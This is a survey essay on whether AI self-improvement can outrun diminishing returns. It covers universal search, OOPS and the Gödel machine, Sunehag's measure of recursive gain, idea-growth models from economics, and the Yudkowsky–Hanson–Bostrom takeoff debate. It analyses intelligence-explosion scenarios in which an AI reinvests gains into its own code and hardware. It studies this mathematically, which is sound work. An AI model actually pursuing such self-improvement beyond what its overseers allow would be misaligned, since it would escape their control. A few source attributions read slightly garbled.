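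It also leaves out the work of evaluating algorithms. The AI reads each algorithm's height directly and without error, and height is defined as the algorithm's ability to search for better algorithms. Wang's searcher gets the same advantage from his scores.

### Universal search

Computer scientists have also designed searchers that come with mathematical guarantees and need no map. Leonid Levin described the basic method in 1973. It runs all possible programs side by side and checks their outputs, until one of them solves the problem. A program that is *l* bits long gets a share 2^(−*l*) of the computing time, so each extra bit halves its share. If a program of length *l* can find a solution and have it checked in time *t*, Levin's search finds one in at most

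2^*l* × *t*

Levin's search does this without anyone knowing the program in advance. If the program's running time grows with the square of the problem's size, so does the search's. But the constant factor can be enormous. If the program takes a millisecond to run and check, the search takes at most about 12 days for a 30-bit program and about 36,000 years for a 50-bit one.

The same idea works well with a short list of methods. In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gives the example of choosing between depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end, and breadth-first search, which explores all branches level by level. Breadth-first search is often better, but it can run out of fast memory and become 10,000 times slower. Running both at half speed takes at most about twice as long as running only the better one.

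Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, reduced the constant factor to 5. His method divides the computing time among three processes. One gets 10 per cent of the time and searches all possible proofs for those showing that some program solves the problem within a certain time limit. Another gets 10 per cent and calculates these limits for the problem at hand. The third gets 80 per cent and runs the program with the best limit so far.

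For example, the standard method for multiplying two *n* × *n* tables of numbers takes about 2*n*³ steps. Some known methods take a number of steps proportional to *n*^2.81. If a still faster method exists, along with a proof of its speed, then Hutter's method takes at most about five times as long as that unknown method on large enough tables.

However, there is a fixed delay before the method finds the proof. Hutter's estimate of this delay doubles with every bit of the proof's length. For a proof of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, it exceeds 10³⁰⁰ steps. Schmidhuber remarks that constants beyond 2⁵⁰⁰ make no sense in this universe, and says both methods may be seen as academic exercises.

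Neither method learns from experience. Levin's search would approach its thousandth problem exactly as it did its first, and the proof search in Hutter's method never changes.

### Reusing earlier solutions

Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, or OOPS, applies Levin's search to a series of problems and stores each successful program. For every new problem, it spends half its time on programs that begin with the most recent solution and half on fresh ones. Both kinds can copy and edit stored code and change how likely each instruction is in the rest of the program. Because a stored routine can make a long program short to describe, reuse can greatly reduce the constant factor in the search time. Shortening the description by ten bits makes the search about 1,000 times faster.

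Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs one at a time between three pegs, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. OOPS couldn't solve the puzzle for more than three discs within a week.

Schmidhuber then trained it on a simpler task, writing a row of 1s followed by the same number of 2s. After about 0.3 days, it found a short program that calls itself and works for rows of any length. Within another two to three days, it found a general program for the Towers of Hanoi and used it to solve puzzles of up to 30 discs, the largest of which takes more than a billion moves. The Hanoi program began by making the search more likely to try instructions from the earlier solution. Schmidhuber calculates that this made the search about 1,000 times faster, and that it would otherwise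 have taken several years.

The training took 0.3 days and saved years, so it easily met the condition for a worthwhile investment. But Schmidhuber chose the training task because it would teach OOPS something about recursion, and he raised the probability of some useful instructions by hand. The improvement also didn't always carry over, since OOPS's earlier solutions to short rows did not help at all when it searched for the general program for 1s and 2s.

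OOPS is guaranteed to take at most about eight times as long on each problem as the best possible searcher with the same starting assumptions and stored code. This guarantee doesn't imply that each problem will be easier than the last. Schmidhuber expects that the useful parts of the store will generally become harder to find as it grows.

Earlier learning programs had a similar problem. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, says they repeatedly "ran out of steam", which led many researchers to regard unlimited self-improvement as a fallacy. Hall offers evolution as a possible counterexample. Each new structure enlarges the space of possible organisms, so by the same reasoning evolution should have stalled at single-celled life. Hall infers that some mechanism keeps narrowing the search as complexity grows, and that software might be able to copy it. Nobody has yet identified this mechanism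 well enough to say how much it would help.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can rewrite all of its own code, including the part that searches for improvements. Its initial software contains a goal and a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and whatever it knows about its surroundings. According to the history of AI *2006* (2007), the machine then searches through pairs of proofs and programs until it finds a proof that running the paired program, which rewrites the software, will serve the goal better.

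The proof must show both that the new code is better than the old and that switching now is better than continuing to look for another rewrite. For this reason, *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* describes each rewrite as globally optimal, so that the machine can't get stuck with a change that only looks good in the short term.

"Optimal" here refers to what the machine can prove from its axioms. According to *Goedel Machines*, the initial proof search is optimal only up to a constant factor, like Levin's search. The machine can later reduce this factor, but only if it can prove that rewriting the search is useful. A Gödel machine could run its original code for a billion years without finding such a proof, and this wouldn't contradict the theorem.

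None of these guarantees gives a rate of improvement. They compare a searcher with the best alternative that has the same information, and if improvements are rare or hard to prove, that alternative improves slowly too. Estimating a rate would require knowing how many useful rewrites exist, how much each one helps and how long it takes to find the next. Working systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code, replace the proofs with tests on programming tasks.

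### Measuring recursive gain

Sunehag proposes a way to check whether a system has become better at improving itself. A round of improvement shows "recursive gain" if it meets two conditions. The system must have helped to produce its successor, and the successor must be able to make either a comparable further improvement with less work or, with the same work, a larger improvement that the old system could not make. Sunehag calls a process recursive self-improvement if recursive gain continues from one generation to the next.

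This is stricter than asking whether each system performs better than the last. A successor may reach a given level more easily only because it starts closer, so each improvement must be measured from the level of the system that produced it.

One of Sunehag's examples is a program that looks up words in an unsorted catalogue. The catalogue contains all 16 words of four binary digits. To find 0000, the program splits the entries into those that begin with 0 and those that begin with 1. It then splits the group beginning with 0 by the second digit, and so on, and it keeps all the groups. When it looks for 1000 next, it can start with the group that begins with 1. Each round makes two more words findable with the least possible work:

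| Round | Word | Instructions in this round | Saving over the previous round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0000 | 735 | – |
| 2 | 1000 | 598 | 137 |
| 3 | 1100 | 525 | 73 |
| 4 | 1110 | 484 | 41 |

The savings in instructions come from the program's own earlier work. If Sunehag undoes the first split made in one round, the next round takes as many instructions as that round did. The process meets the definition of recursive self-improvement, but the savings shrink each time. It stops after four rounds because its list of words to look up ends there. By then, 8 of the 16 words can be found with the minimum number of instructions. Of the 484 instructions in the fourth round, 459 are overhead that sorting cannot remove. The rate of improvement per instruction rises by only about half over the whole process.

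Improvements of the same size can't keep taking fewer instructions forever. If the first takes 735 instructions and each later one takes at least one fewer than the one before, the count can fall at most 734 times. To continue beyond that, the system has to make larger improvements or receive more information with each task.

Recursive gain also differs from faster progress in calendar time. Suppose one improvement takes 100 hours of human work and 10 hours of machine work, and the next takes 20 hours of human work and 50 hours of machine work. If the human and machine work run in parallel, the calendar time falls from 100 hours to 50, even though the machine work rises fivefold. Sunehag therefore counts recursive gain and calendar progress separately.

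Applying the test to real systems also requires deciding which improvements are comparable. In the catalogue, every round adds two words. For AI systems, the answer depends on the unit of performance, as it does for returns to search.

### The cost of recognising a better searcher

Gains can compound if the searcher can tell, reliably and with little computation, which candidates are better at finding further improvements. Such candidates must also exist, and the search must be able to reach them. The models of Wang and niplav give the searcher this information without any computation. The Gödel machine uses proofs, which are very reliable, but there is no limit on how much computation it may take to find one.

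The most direct test is to let two search methods run and count the improvements each one finds. Suppose the current method finds one improvement per 1,000 evaluations. The number of evaluations that each method needs before the difference reaches twice its typical random error depends on how much better the new method is:

| Advantage of the new method | Evaluations needed for each method |
|---|---|
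| 100% | 12,000 |
| 10% | 840,000 |
| 1% | 80 million |

Some of this testing is useful because a trial search also finds real improvements. But if most new methods are worse than the current one, much of it is wasted. Among small advantages, one that is ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as long to detect. A searcher whose improvements get smaller therefore needs longer tests to recognise each one, and by the investment condition it will at some point do better to keep its current method.

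It takes less computation to measure how well each method does on a set of practice tasks. Sunehag describes a search that tests every routine up to a certain length this way. It runs each one alongside a slow method that is sure to work, so even a routine that never finishes can't block the test. The routine it selects never needs more total work on the practice tasks than the slow method alone. But this guarantee covers only the practice tasks, and the routine may save no work on later ones, which for self-improvement include finding the next improvement.

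## Can a growing number of combinations offset diminishing returns?

Every useful routine a searcher finds can become part of a larger program. Ten routines that a program can include or leave out give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give more than a million. This growth might offset the diminishing returns to each evaluation. Economists have studied the same problem, because inventors also look for rare good ideas among many bad ones, yet productivity has grown roughly exponentially for a long time.

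### Growth from more and more researchers

In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, Samuel Kortum (1997) models invention as repeated draws from a fixed distribution. Each researcher has ideas at a constant rate, each idea is a way of making some product, and producers use only the best idea found so far for each product.

If the number of researchers stays constant, new records become steadily rarer, as in any series of repeated draws. For records to keep arriving at a constant rate, the total number of ideas tried must grow by a fixed percentage each year, so the number of researchers must grow exponentially. Kortum wanted to explain why patenting had stayed roughly constant for forty years while research employment rose sharply.

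A constant flow of improvements produces exponential growth only if each one raises quality by the same percentage on average. *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994) proves that the percentage gain from an improvement is independent of the level already reached only if idea quality follows a Pareto distribution. If the Pareto exponent is *α* and the number of ideas tried grows at rate *g*, the best idea improves at rate *g*/*α*. Kortum cites estimates of 1/*α* generally below 0.1, which imply that doubling all past research would generally raise productivity by no more than about 7 per cent.

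With an exponential tail, the same growth in research adds only a constant amount to quality each year, so the percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

### More combinations than anyone can process

Kortum's model leaves out combinations. In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), Weitzman makes them central and compares research to a plant-breeding station that crosses existing varieties to get new ones.

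Ten varieties make 45 pairs. If every pair yielded one new variety, the station would have 55 varieties after the first round, 1,495 after the second and about 1.1 million after the third. This is much faster than exponential growth, but no station could raise that many plants. Weitzman concludes that the capacity to turn potential ideas into usable ones ultimately limits growth. With so many combinations, the searcher won't run out of candidates, but the next test won't be more productive.

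### How combinations can rescue a thin tail

The economist Charles Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, joined the two approaches. (He is not the Jones of the Hex experiments.) In his model, an invention is a recipe that includes or leaves out each of *N* ingredients, so there are 2^*N* recipes. The quality of each recipe is an independent draw from the same distribution. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, the argument has three steps:

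1. The best of *K* draws is about ln *K*.
2. With *K* = 2^*N* recipes, the best is therefore about *N* × ln 2, or 0.69*N*.
3. If *N* grows by 10 per cent a year, so does the quality of the best recipe.

The logarithm that made returns so poor cancels the exponential growth in the number of recipes. Jones works out what happens for other tails:

| Tail of the distribution | Best result if the number of draws grows exponentially | Best result if the number of ingredients grows exponentially at rate *g* |
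|---|---|---|
| Pareto | Exponential growth | The growth rate itself rises exponentially |
| Lognormal | Slower than exponential | The growth rate itself rises exponentially |
| Exponential | Linear growth | Exponential growth at rate *g* |
| Normal | Grows as the square root of time | Exponential growth at rate *g*/2 |
| Gompertz (thinner still) | Grows as the logarithm of time | Linear growth |

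Every result in the last column requires the number of ingredients to grow exponentially, in addition to combining them. In Jones's model this growth comes from a growing population of researchers. If the number of researchers stayed constant and each added ingredients at a fixed rate, *N* would grow linearly, and with an exponential tail the best recipe would improve only linearly.

Jones also finds a distribution that gives exponential growth from a constant number of draws per year. Its tail is so heavy that about one candidate in 7 has a value above 1,000, and one in 14 has a value above a million. He uses it to illustrate the method and doesn't consider it realistic.

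The models of Kortum and Jones make different predictions about patents. In Kortum's model, a constant flow of large improvements sustains growth, whereas in Jones's the improvements are small, so their number has to rise exponentially. The US Patent Office granted about 40,000 patents to American inventors in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fits Kortum's model. In 2019 it granted them 186,000, and Jones takes the increase as support for his own model, though he acknowledges that legal reforms may have changed what counts as a patent. A separate measure of breakthrough patents was fairly flat from 1950 to 1980, then rose steeply. The evidence slightly favours Jones's model, but a rising number of good ideas doesn't show that anyone evaluated all the possible combinations.

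### The cost of testing every recipe

Jones's researchers learn the quality of every new recipe whenever they add an ingredient. The 11th ingredient creates 1,024 new recipes and the 61st creates more than a quintillion, but in the simplest version of the model both take the same effort. The table shows what happens if a machine has to test the recipes one at a time, at a billion a second:

| Ingredients | Recipes | Average quality of the best | Time to test them all |
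|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.5 | 1 microsecond |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 21.4 | 1 second |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 42.2 | 37 years |
| 120 | 1.3 × 10³⁶ | 83.8 | 42 quintillion years |

Doubling the ingredients still doubles the quality of the best recipe, but it also squares the number of tests. After *E* tests, the machine has found a recipe of quality ln *E*, the same as it would from *E* draws without combinations. Combinations therefore don't offset diminishing returns for a searcher that has to try each candidate.

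Jones replies that his model matches the growth in patents and publications. He also argues that only the good ideas take time to evaluate. He quotes a remark attributed to the economist George Akerlof, that most combinations are like chicken ice cream, and suggests that researchers can discard those quickly. Similarly, chess grandmasters often find the best move without examining billions of positions. Jones adds that research teams have been getting larger, perhaps because the best recipes take more people to evaluate.

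The most important reply is that a searcher can reject recipes like chicken ice cream without fully testing them, but that isn't enough if it still has to glance at each one. If a glance takes a millionth of the effort of a full test, the searcher can cover a million times as many recipes. Each added ingredient doubles the number of possible recipes, so this gain covers only about 20 more ingredients. The searcher has to reject whole groups of recipes at once, as alpha-beta search does with chess moves.

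Jones assumes that the qualities of different recipes are independent, even when the recipes share ingredients. Testing one recipe therefore gives no information about any other, and by the no-free-lunch theorem every order of testing does equally well on average. Jones expects his growth result to survive some correlation between recipes, provided that it weakens quickly with distance, but leaves this for later work. Applying the model to a self-improving AI requires enough correlation for the AI to judge recipes with little computation, and then a demonstration that the best recipe still improves as fast as it does with independent draws.

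A growing number of combinations can offset diminishing returns in favourable cases, such as when each ingredient raises or lowers quality by one unit, whatever else is in the recipe. A searcher can then test the plain recipe and each ingredient on its own, and combine all those that help. With 60 ingredients this takes 61 tests, while testing every combination would take 1.2 × 10¹⁸. If half the ingredients help, the best recipe is 30 units better than the plain one. With 120 ingredients, it is 60 units better and takes 121 tests to find. Quality then grows linearly with the number of tests instead of logarithmically.

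But some ingredients, such as chicken and ice cream, are good only separately. If quality also depends on which pairs of ingredients occur together, 60 ingredients take 1,831 tests, and finding the best recipe from the results can still be computationally hard. If it depends on larger groups, the number of tests climbs back towards 2^*N*.

Real problems lie between these extremes. In the Hex experiments, when the board grew from 8×8 to 9×9, the compute needed for perfect play rose roughly as the number of possible arrangements to the power 0.1. The networks avoided enumerating almost all of the arrangements, but the compute they needed still grew exponentially.

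### AI as a predictor of good combinations

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2017), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, model AI as a tool that predicts which combinations are worth trying. A researcher who can draw on *a* pieces of knowledge has *Z* = 2^*a* possible combinations, and makes discoveries at a rate proportional to

(*Z*^*θ* − 1)/*θ*

The parameter *θ* measures how well discoveries keep up with the number of combinations. As *θ* approaches zero, the formula becomes ln *Z*, which is proportional to *a*. Better prediction raises *θ*, and small changes matter a great deal:

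| *θ* | Discovery rate with 20 pieces of knowledge | With 40 pieces | Effect of doubling knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 28 | 2 times as fast |
| 0.1 | 30 | 150 | 5 times as fast |
| 0.5 | 2,046 | 2.1 million | about 1,000 times as fast |

If *θ* stays even slightly above zero, the growth rate of knowledge eventually rises without limit. Agrawal and colleagues assume instead that *θ* falls towards zero as knowledge accumulates, because the search eventually becomes too complex for any method of prediction. A better predictor then speeds up discovery for a while but leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged. They say they favour this assumption partly because a growth rate that rises without limit would break any reasonable growth model. That is a sensible reason for an economist, but it isn't evidence about what AI will do. In their model, the answer depends on *θ*, which they don't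 estimate.

AI can also help researchers find existing knowledge, as a search engine does. In the model, this does raise long-run growth, provided that the number of researchers keeps growing. When *θ* is above zero, merging two teams that know different things more than doubles their discoveries, because the merged team can combine knowledge that neither had in full. Members who all know the same things count as one person, so identical AI copies would gain nothing from pooling what they know.

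*Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2024), the later version of this work, looks more closely at the tests. A searcher ranks candidates with a predictive model and then tests them in order, at a cost per test. Suppose one molecule in 1,000 works and a laboratory can afford 100 tests. If it chooses molecules at random, it has a 9.5 per cent chance of finding at least one that works. If a model can pick 100 molecules that each have a 5 per cent chance of working, the laboratory's chance of success rises to 99.4 per cent.

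The expected wait for a success drops from 1,000 tests to 20. But a laboratory that runs one test a day gains nothing more from a model that ranks molecules faster without ranking them better. Agrawal and colleagues warn that the gains from AI may not appear without significant investment in testing capacity. Weitzman's limit applies here too, at a later stage of the process. For a self-improving AI, the equivalent of the laboratory is whatever trains and tests each candidate successor.

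How much prediction helps also varies between fields. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) contrast biology, which has plenty of data to learn from, with physics, where the anomalies that might prompt a new theory are sparse. They find that tools for designing candidates, such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold, are strong, while tools for choosing which questions to ask have subtler effects. They model AI as an aid to human researchers rather than a replacement, so their results don't describe a loop that runs without people.

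### When the ingredients run out

In all these models, growth can continue indefinitely only if the supply of candidates never runs out. Jones meets this condition by letting new ideas serve as ingredients for later ones, which makes the number of possible recipes effectively infinite. But a computer with a fixed amount of memory can hold only finitely many different programs.

Suppose there are only 100 ingredients, and a searcher that has covered 10 of them increases the number covered by 10 per cent a year. With an exponential tail, the best recipe improves about ninefold over 24 years, then stops improving because the ingredients have run out. A much longer list delays the end, but by less than in proportion to its length. A one-megabyte program has 8 million bits, and if each bit counts as an ingredient, a searcher that starts with 100 of them reaches the last after about 118 years at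 the same growth rate. If the number covered doubled every month instead, the searcher would reach the last bit in just over 16 months.

Researchers in Kortum's model use up candidates far more slowly because they test them one at a time. If the total number of tests starts at one and grows by 10 per cent a year, a space of 2¹⁰⁰ candidates lasts more than 700 years. In Weitzman's model, a finite supply of ideas makes no difference until the capacity to process them catches up with it. In the model of Agrawal and colleagues, a fixed positive *θ* makes discovery accelerate, which exhausts any finite set of combinations sooner and at a finite date.

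Quality can also come close to its limit long before the ingredients run out. If the quality of recipes is spread evenly between 0 and 1, each new ingredient halves the remaining distance to a perfect recipe, and after 20 ingredients only about a millionth of it is left.

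## When does compounding outrun diminishing returns?

Self-improvement accelerates when, from one gain to the next, the system's speed grows by a larger factor than the difficulty does. The forum post *Why AI may not foom* describes each possible improvement by how much it multiplies performance and how much intellectual work it takes. A system will tend to make the easy and fruitful improvements first, so later ones take more work or help less. Chalmers, whom the post quotes, called this "perhaps the most serious structural obstacle" to his proportionality thesis.

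Suppose a system improves in equal steps. The first step takes one day of work at the starting speed, and each later step takes twice as much work as the one before. The outcome depends on how much each step speeds up the system:

| Speed-up from each step | Days for each of the first four steps | Days for 10 steps | Days for 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1,023 | about 1 million |
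| 1.5 times | 1, 1.3, 1.8, 2.4 | 50 | 943 |
| 2 times | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 4 times | 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ | just under 2 | just under 2 |

The returns to work are equally poor in all four rows, since each step takes twice as much work as the one before. But in the last row the steps come faster and faster, and infinitely many would fit into two days.

### The condition in symbols

Let *q* be the quality of the system, and suppose that reaching quality *q* takes e^(*q*/*a*) evaluations in total. Quality then grows with the logarithm of the number of evaluations, as it does when candidates follow an exponential distribution. The constant *a* is the quality the searcher gains each time it multiplies its total evaluations by e (about 2.7). A system of quality *q* runs *v*(*q*) evaluations per unit of time.

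1. Raising the quality from *q* to *q* + d*q* takes another (1/*a*) × e^(*q*/*a*) × d*q* evaluations.
2. Dividing by *v*(*q*) gives the time this takes.
3. The rate of improvement is therefore d*q*/d*t* = *a* × *v*(*q*) × e^(−*q*/*a*).

If the speed *v* is constant, *q* grows only as the logarithm of time. Now let the speed rise with quality as e^(*bq*), so that each extra unit of quality multiplies it by the same factor. Then

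d*q*/d*t* = *a* × e^((*b* − 1/*a*)*q*)

If *b* is less than 1/*a*, every gain slows the next one, and *q* still grows logarithmically. If *b* equals 1/*a*, *q* grows linearly. If *b* is greater than 1/*a*, every gain speeds up the next, and *q* becomes infinite in finite time. In the table, 1/*a* is the natural logarithm of 2 and *b* is the natural logarithm of the speed-up, so the threshold is a doubling of speed per step.

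Setting *A* = e^*q* recovers the standard equation for self-improvement:

d*A*/d*t* = *aA*^*r*, with *r* = 1 + *b* − 1/*a*

Below the threshold *r* is less than 1, at the threshold *A* grows exponentially, and above it *A* has a vertical asymptote.

The condition can also be written without any measure of quality. If *n* is the total number of evaluations so far, the system runs *n*^(*ab*) evaluations per unit of time. Progress runs away if *ab* is greater than 1, that is, if doubling the total more than doubles the rate of new evaluations. Both quantities are counts, so the threshold is the same whether quality is measured by Elo ratings or strengths, or by *q* or e^*q*.

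This version also works for other distributions. With normally distributed candidates, going from 100 evaluations to 10,000 raises the expected best by about 1.3 standard deviations, but going from 10,000 to a million raises it by only about 1.0. For a system to stay at the threshold, each of those gains would have to make it a hundred times faster. A thin tail makes the condition harder to meet but doesn't rule it out.

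A better generator can also count as a speedup. If one evaluation with the new generator achieves as much as ten with the old one, the system is ten times faster for this purpose. The coverage curves for language models roughly fit this pattern, since stronger models in a family needed fewer samples by a constant factor.

### The same condition in growth economics

Economists reached the same equation from the study of research. In 1995 Charles Jones, whose model of recipes came later, proposed that technology *A* grows as

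d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* *A*^(1−*β*)

Here *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is their productivity. The duplication parameter *λ* is at most 1, and is below 1 when researchers get in each other's way or repeat each other's work. The difficulty parameter *β* is positive when ideas get harder to find. With a constant number of researchers, any positive *β* prevents even exponential growth.

Recent models of AI research let the AI supply the labour. If *A* is the efficiency of the software and *C* is the amount of computing hardware, the AI labour force is *L* = *CA*. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* substitutes this into Jones's equation and, with *C* held fixed, gets

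*r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*

So *λ* corresponds to *b*, and *β* to 1/*a*. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^*β* times as much research as the last. It also doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies its research output by 2^*λ*. Suppose *λ* is 0.8 and the first doubling takes a year. If *β* is 1.2, each doubling takes 1.32 times as long as the last. If *β* is 0.5, each takes 0.81 times as long, and infinitely many doublings would take only about 5.3 years in total. Because *λ* can't exceed 1, a *β* of 1 or more rules out runaway growth in this model.

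Past growth can give some information about the ratio of *λ* to *β*. If research effort and technology have both grown exponentially for a long time, Jones's equation implies that

*λ*/*β* = growth rate of technology / growth rate of research effort

A field is above the threshold if its output has grown faster than its research effort. Estimates of *r* for AI research rely on this kind of comparison. It is relevant to self-improvement only if the output can then replace the researchers.

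### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

Yudkowsky compares the possible outcomes with a nuclear reactor. There, *k* is the average number of neutrons that one neutron produces through fission. If *k* is below 1 the reaction dies out, and above 1 it grows. Yudkowsky describes three positions on AI with the same letter:

- In the "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1, because search spaces are exponentially large and returns are logarithmic.
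- In the "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, as it seems to have been for the world economy. AI speeds up growth gradually, and no single system matters much.
- In the "intelligence explosion", *k* is well above 1, because an AI can quickly put its gains back into its own hardware and algorithms.

Yudkowsky attributes roughly the combustion view to the economist Robin Hanson, but notes that Hanson hasn't confirmed it. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the speed of AI self-improvement online in late 2008.

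The argument that recursive self-improvement fizzles out assumes that a system gains log *w* from putting *w* units of work into improving itself. If it adds that gain to its work, it next gains log(*w* + log *w*), and so on. Starting from 1,000 units, the first three gains are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915, so reinvestment adds almost nothing.

But this calculation adds the gain to the work, as if a system that improved by 6.9 points could do 6.9 more units on top of 1,000. If each point doubled the system's speed, the same gain would let it do 120 times as much work. Logarithmic returns give *a*, but the fizzle also requires a low *b*, which exponentially large search spaces don't imply.

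The argument for an explosion rests on the AI's ability to reinvest its gains, but reinvestment may not be enough to overcome diminishing returns. In Jones's equation, letting the output supply the labour raises *r* from 1 − *β* to 1 − *β* + *λ*. If *λ* is 0.8 and *β* is 1.5, *r* rises only from −0.5 to 0.3, and progress still slows in percentage terms.

Yudkowsky lists conflicting historical observations about the returns. Intel's spending on each generation of processors grew exponentially, but computing power doubled in less time than the spending did. At that rate, processors that could do all the work of designing and making their successors would be above the threshold. The number of scientific papers has doubled about every 27 years, but he doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970.

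Chess software also improved much faster than the curve for a fixed program would suggest. Deep Rybka 3 reached a rating of about 3,200 on an ordinary computer, while IBM's Deep Blue had about 2,700 on a machine with five times the arithmetic speed. If anything, the hardware gap was larger than that, because Deep Blue also used special chess chips. Yudkowsky concludes that no single law covers all these cases and that a forecast needs a model of what causes the returns in each.

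He also describes asking the futurist Ray Kurzweil why Moore's Law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, would continue at the same pace once machines far smarter than people were designing the chips. Kurzweil's impromptu answer seemed to be that the work might get harder at the same rate as the designers got better, which amounts to assuming that *b* equals 1/*a*. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two rates should match.

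### Is there anything between flat and explosive?

In the blog post *Hard takeoff*, Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that a closed loop should either "peter out rapidly" or "go FOOM", meaning improve itself extremely rapidly. Anything in between would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns, which he considers unlikely.

Exact exponential growth does need exactly *r* = 1. But growth near that value can look much the same for a long time. The table shows a system that starts at *A* = 1 and initially improves by 10 per cent a year:

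| *r* | After 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 12 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 58 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 148 | 22,026 |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 1,024 | infinite |
| 1.5 | 4.0 | infinite since year 20 | – |

With *r* = 0.9, the system improves a thousandfold in a century and neither levels off nor explodes. Its percentage growth rate halves over that century. The claim of a sharp divide is true only if *r* is far from 1 or if the system can improve by many orders of magnitude.

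In a related objection, a commenter on the post asked how Yudkowsky could say that a takeoff might take an hour or a day, but not six months, when he had also written that nobody could predict its course quantitatively. Yudkowsky replied that timescales convenient for humans are a small part of a large range of possible speeds, so a self-improving AI would probably be faster or slower than that. The commenter answered that such an AI doesn't start at a random speed, because people build it, perhaps over many years, and it depends at first on the human economy for parts. That ties its early growth rate to the human timescale, whatever happens later.

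The post also argues that because Moore's Law is exponential with human researchers, it would be odd if it stayed exponential once the improving computers did the research. This would follow if human effort had been constant, because exponential growth from constant effort means *β* is zero. But Intel's effort grew exponentially, so part of the observed growth came from the extra effort, and the loop could be slower or faster than exponential once the machines have to supply the effort.

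### The curve of capability

The forum post *Why our universe has already had its one and only foom*, by rwallace, starts from the rule that each doubling of resources adds roughly the same amount of capability. The writer once added half a megabyte of memory to an Amiga computer and, about two decades later, 2,048 megabytes to a newer machine. The second upgrade was four thousand times larger but felt about the same, because each roughly doubled the machine's memory.

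The post finds this pattern in chess and Go ratings, in rocketry, and in the brains of animals from worms to vertebrates. Human evolution is its one exception. Brains grew only about threefold over five or six million years, yet this produced a jump to general symbolic thought. The post suggests that apes already had highly developed brains that lacked one ability, and that gaining it made everything else more useful. Since AI researchers work on every promising ability at once, rwallace expects no such gap in AI and therefore no sudden takeoff.

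The derivation above uses a search curve with a constant gain per doubling, which fixes *a* but leaves *b* open. The post's examples differ in *b*. A better chess program doesn't make anyone better at writing chess programs, so *b* is about zero. Chip design is different, because each generation of computers helps to design the next. According to the post, designing each generation in a given amount of time takes twice as much computing power as designing the one before. If each generation also supplies twice as much computing power, and computers do all the design work, *b* equals 1/*a* and computing power grows exponentially. Constant gains per doubling therefore don't have to make self-improvement peter out, though in this case the growth rate stays constant.

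A commenter objected that new algorithms can break the rule. Estimates based on faster computers implied that factoring RSA-129, a 129-digit number published as a challenge, would take at least hundreds of years. Better factoring methods made this possible much sooner. A self-sustaining loop would need such jumps to keep coming, and one example doesn't show that they do.

Felten's argument from chess, in Princeton CITP, instead attributes the diminishing returns to the machine doing the designing. If a machine of intelligence *I* improves at a rate proportional to log *I*, its intelligence after time *T* grows like *T* log *T*, barely faster than linearly. Each unit of intelligence is no harder to add than the last, but a machine of intelligence one billion adds units only 1.5 times as fast as a machine of intelligence one million. Such a model can't produce an explosion, but its only support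 is the analogy with chess, which depends on the choice of unit.

### Recalcitrance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), divides the speed of improvement into two parts:

rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. If the system contributes effort in proportion to its intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall (2015) objects in *Don't Fear the Reaper* that recalcitrance may rise, for example because the system finds the easy improvements first and has to search longer for the rest. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the rate of improvement approaches a constant, so growth is only linear.

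More generally, if optimisation power grows as *I*^*x* and recalcitrance as *I*^*y*, then *r* = *x* − *y*. Benthall compares only *r* = 1 and *r* = 0. He treats exponential growth as an intelligence explosion, but exponential growth can be slow. As Princeton CITP points out, a savings account that pays 1 per cent also grows exponentially. The percentage growth rate rises only if *x* − *y* is greater than 1. If optimisation power is only proportional to intelligence, recalcitrance would have to fall as intelligence grows.

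Benthall then asks how far a system could improve its predictions by changing only itself. He uses Bayes' rule, the formula for updating the probability of a hypothesis in light of data, and considers four things a system could improve:

- **Accuracy.** It can apply the formula more exactly, but never better than perfectly.
- **Speed.** It can compute faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- **Starting beliefs.** It has no basis for improving these without data.
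- **Data.** It can collect more, but only by interacting with the world.

From this Benthall infers that an AI can't improve itself explosively by rewriting its algorithms alone. But he doesn't estimate how far below the limits on accuracy and speed a real system starts, and a program could accelerate for a long time before it came near either. His stronger point is that if hardware and data get harder to acquire as the system improves, recalcitrance rises, and nothing in the system's code can prevent that. He says his argument isn't decisive.

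### Naam's quadratic example

Ramez Naam also used numbers to argue against a takeoff, in two posts that *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes. He argues that if designing a mind of intelligence *N* takes work proportional to *N*², an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new AI only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself.

The 70 per cent comes from assuming that a designer of intelligence 1 can design another of intelligence 1. A designer of intelligence 2 does twice the work, which is enough to design one of intelligence √2, or 1.41, about 70 per cent of 2. But on this assumption, a team of intelligence 1 could never have built the AI of intelligence 2.

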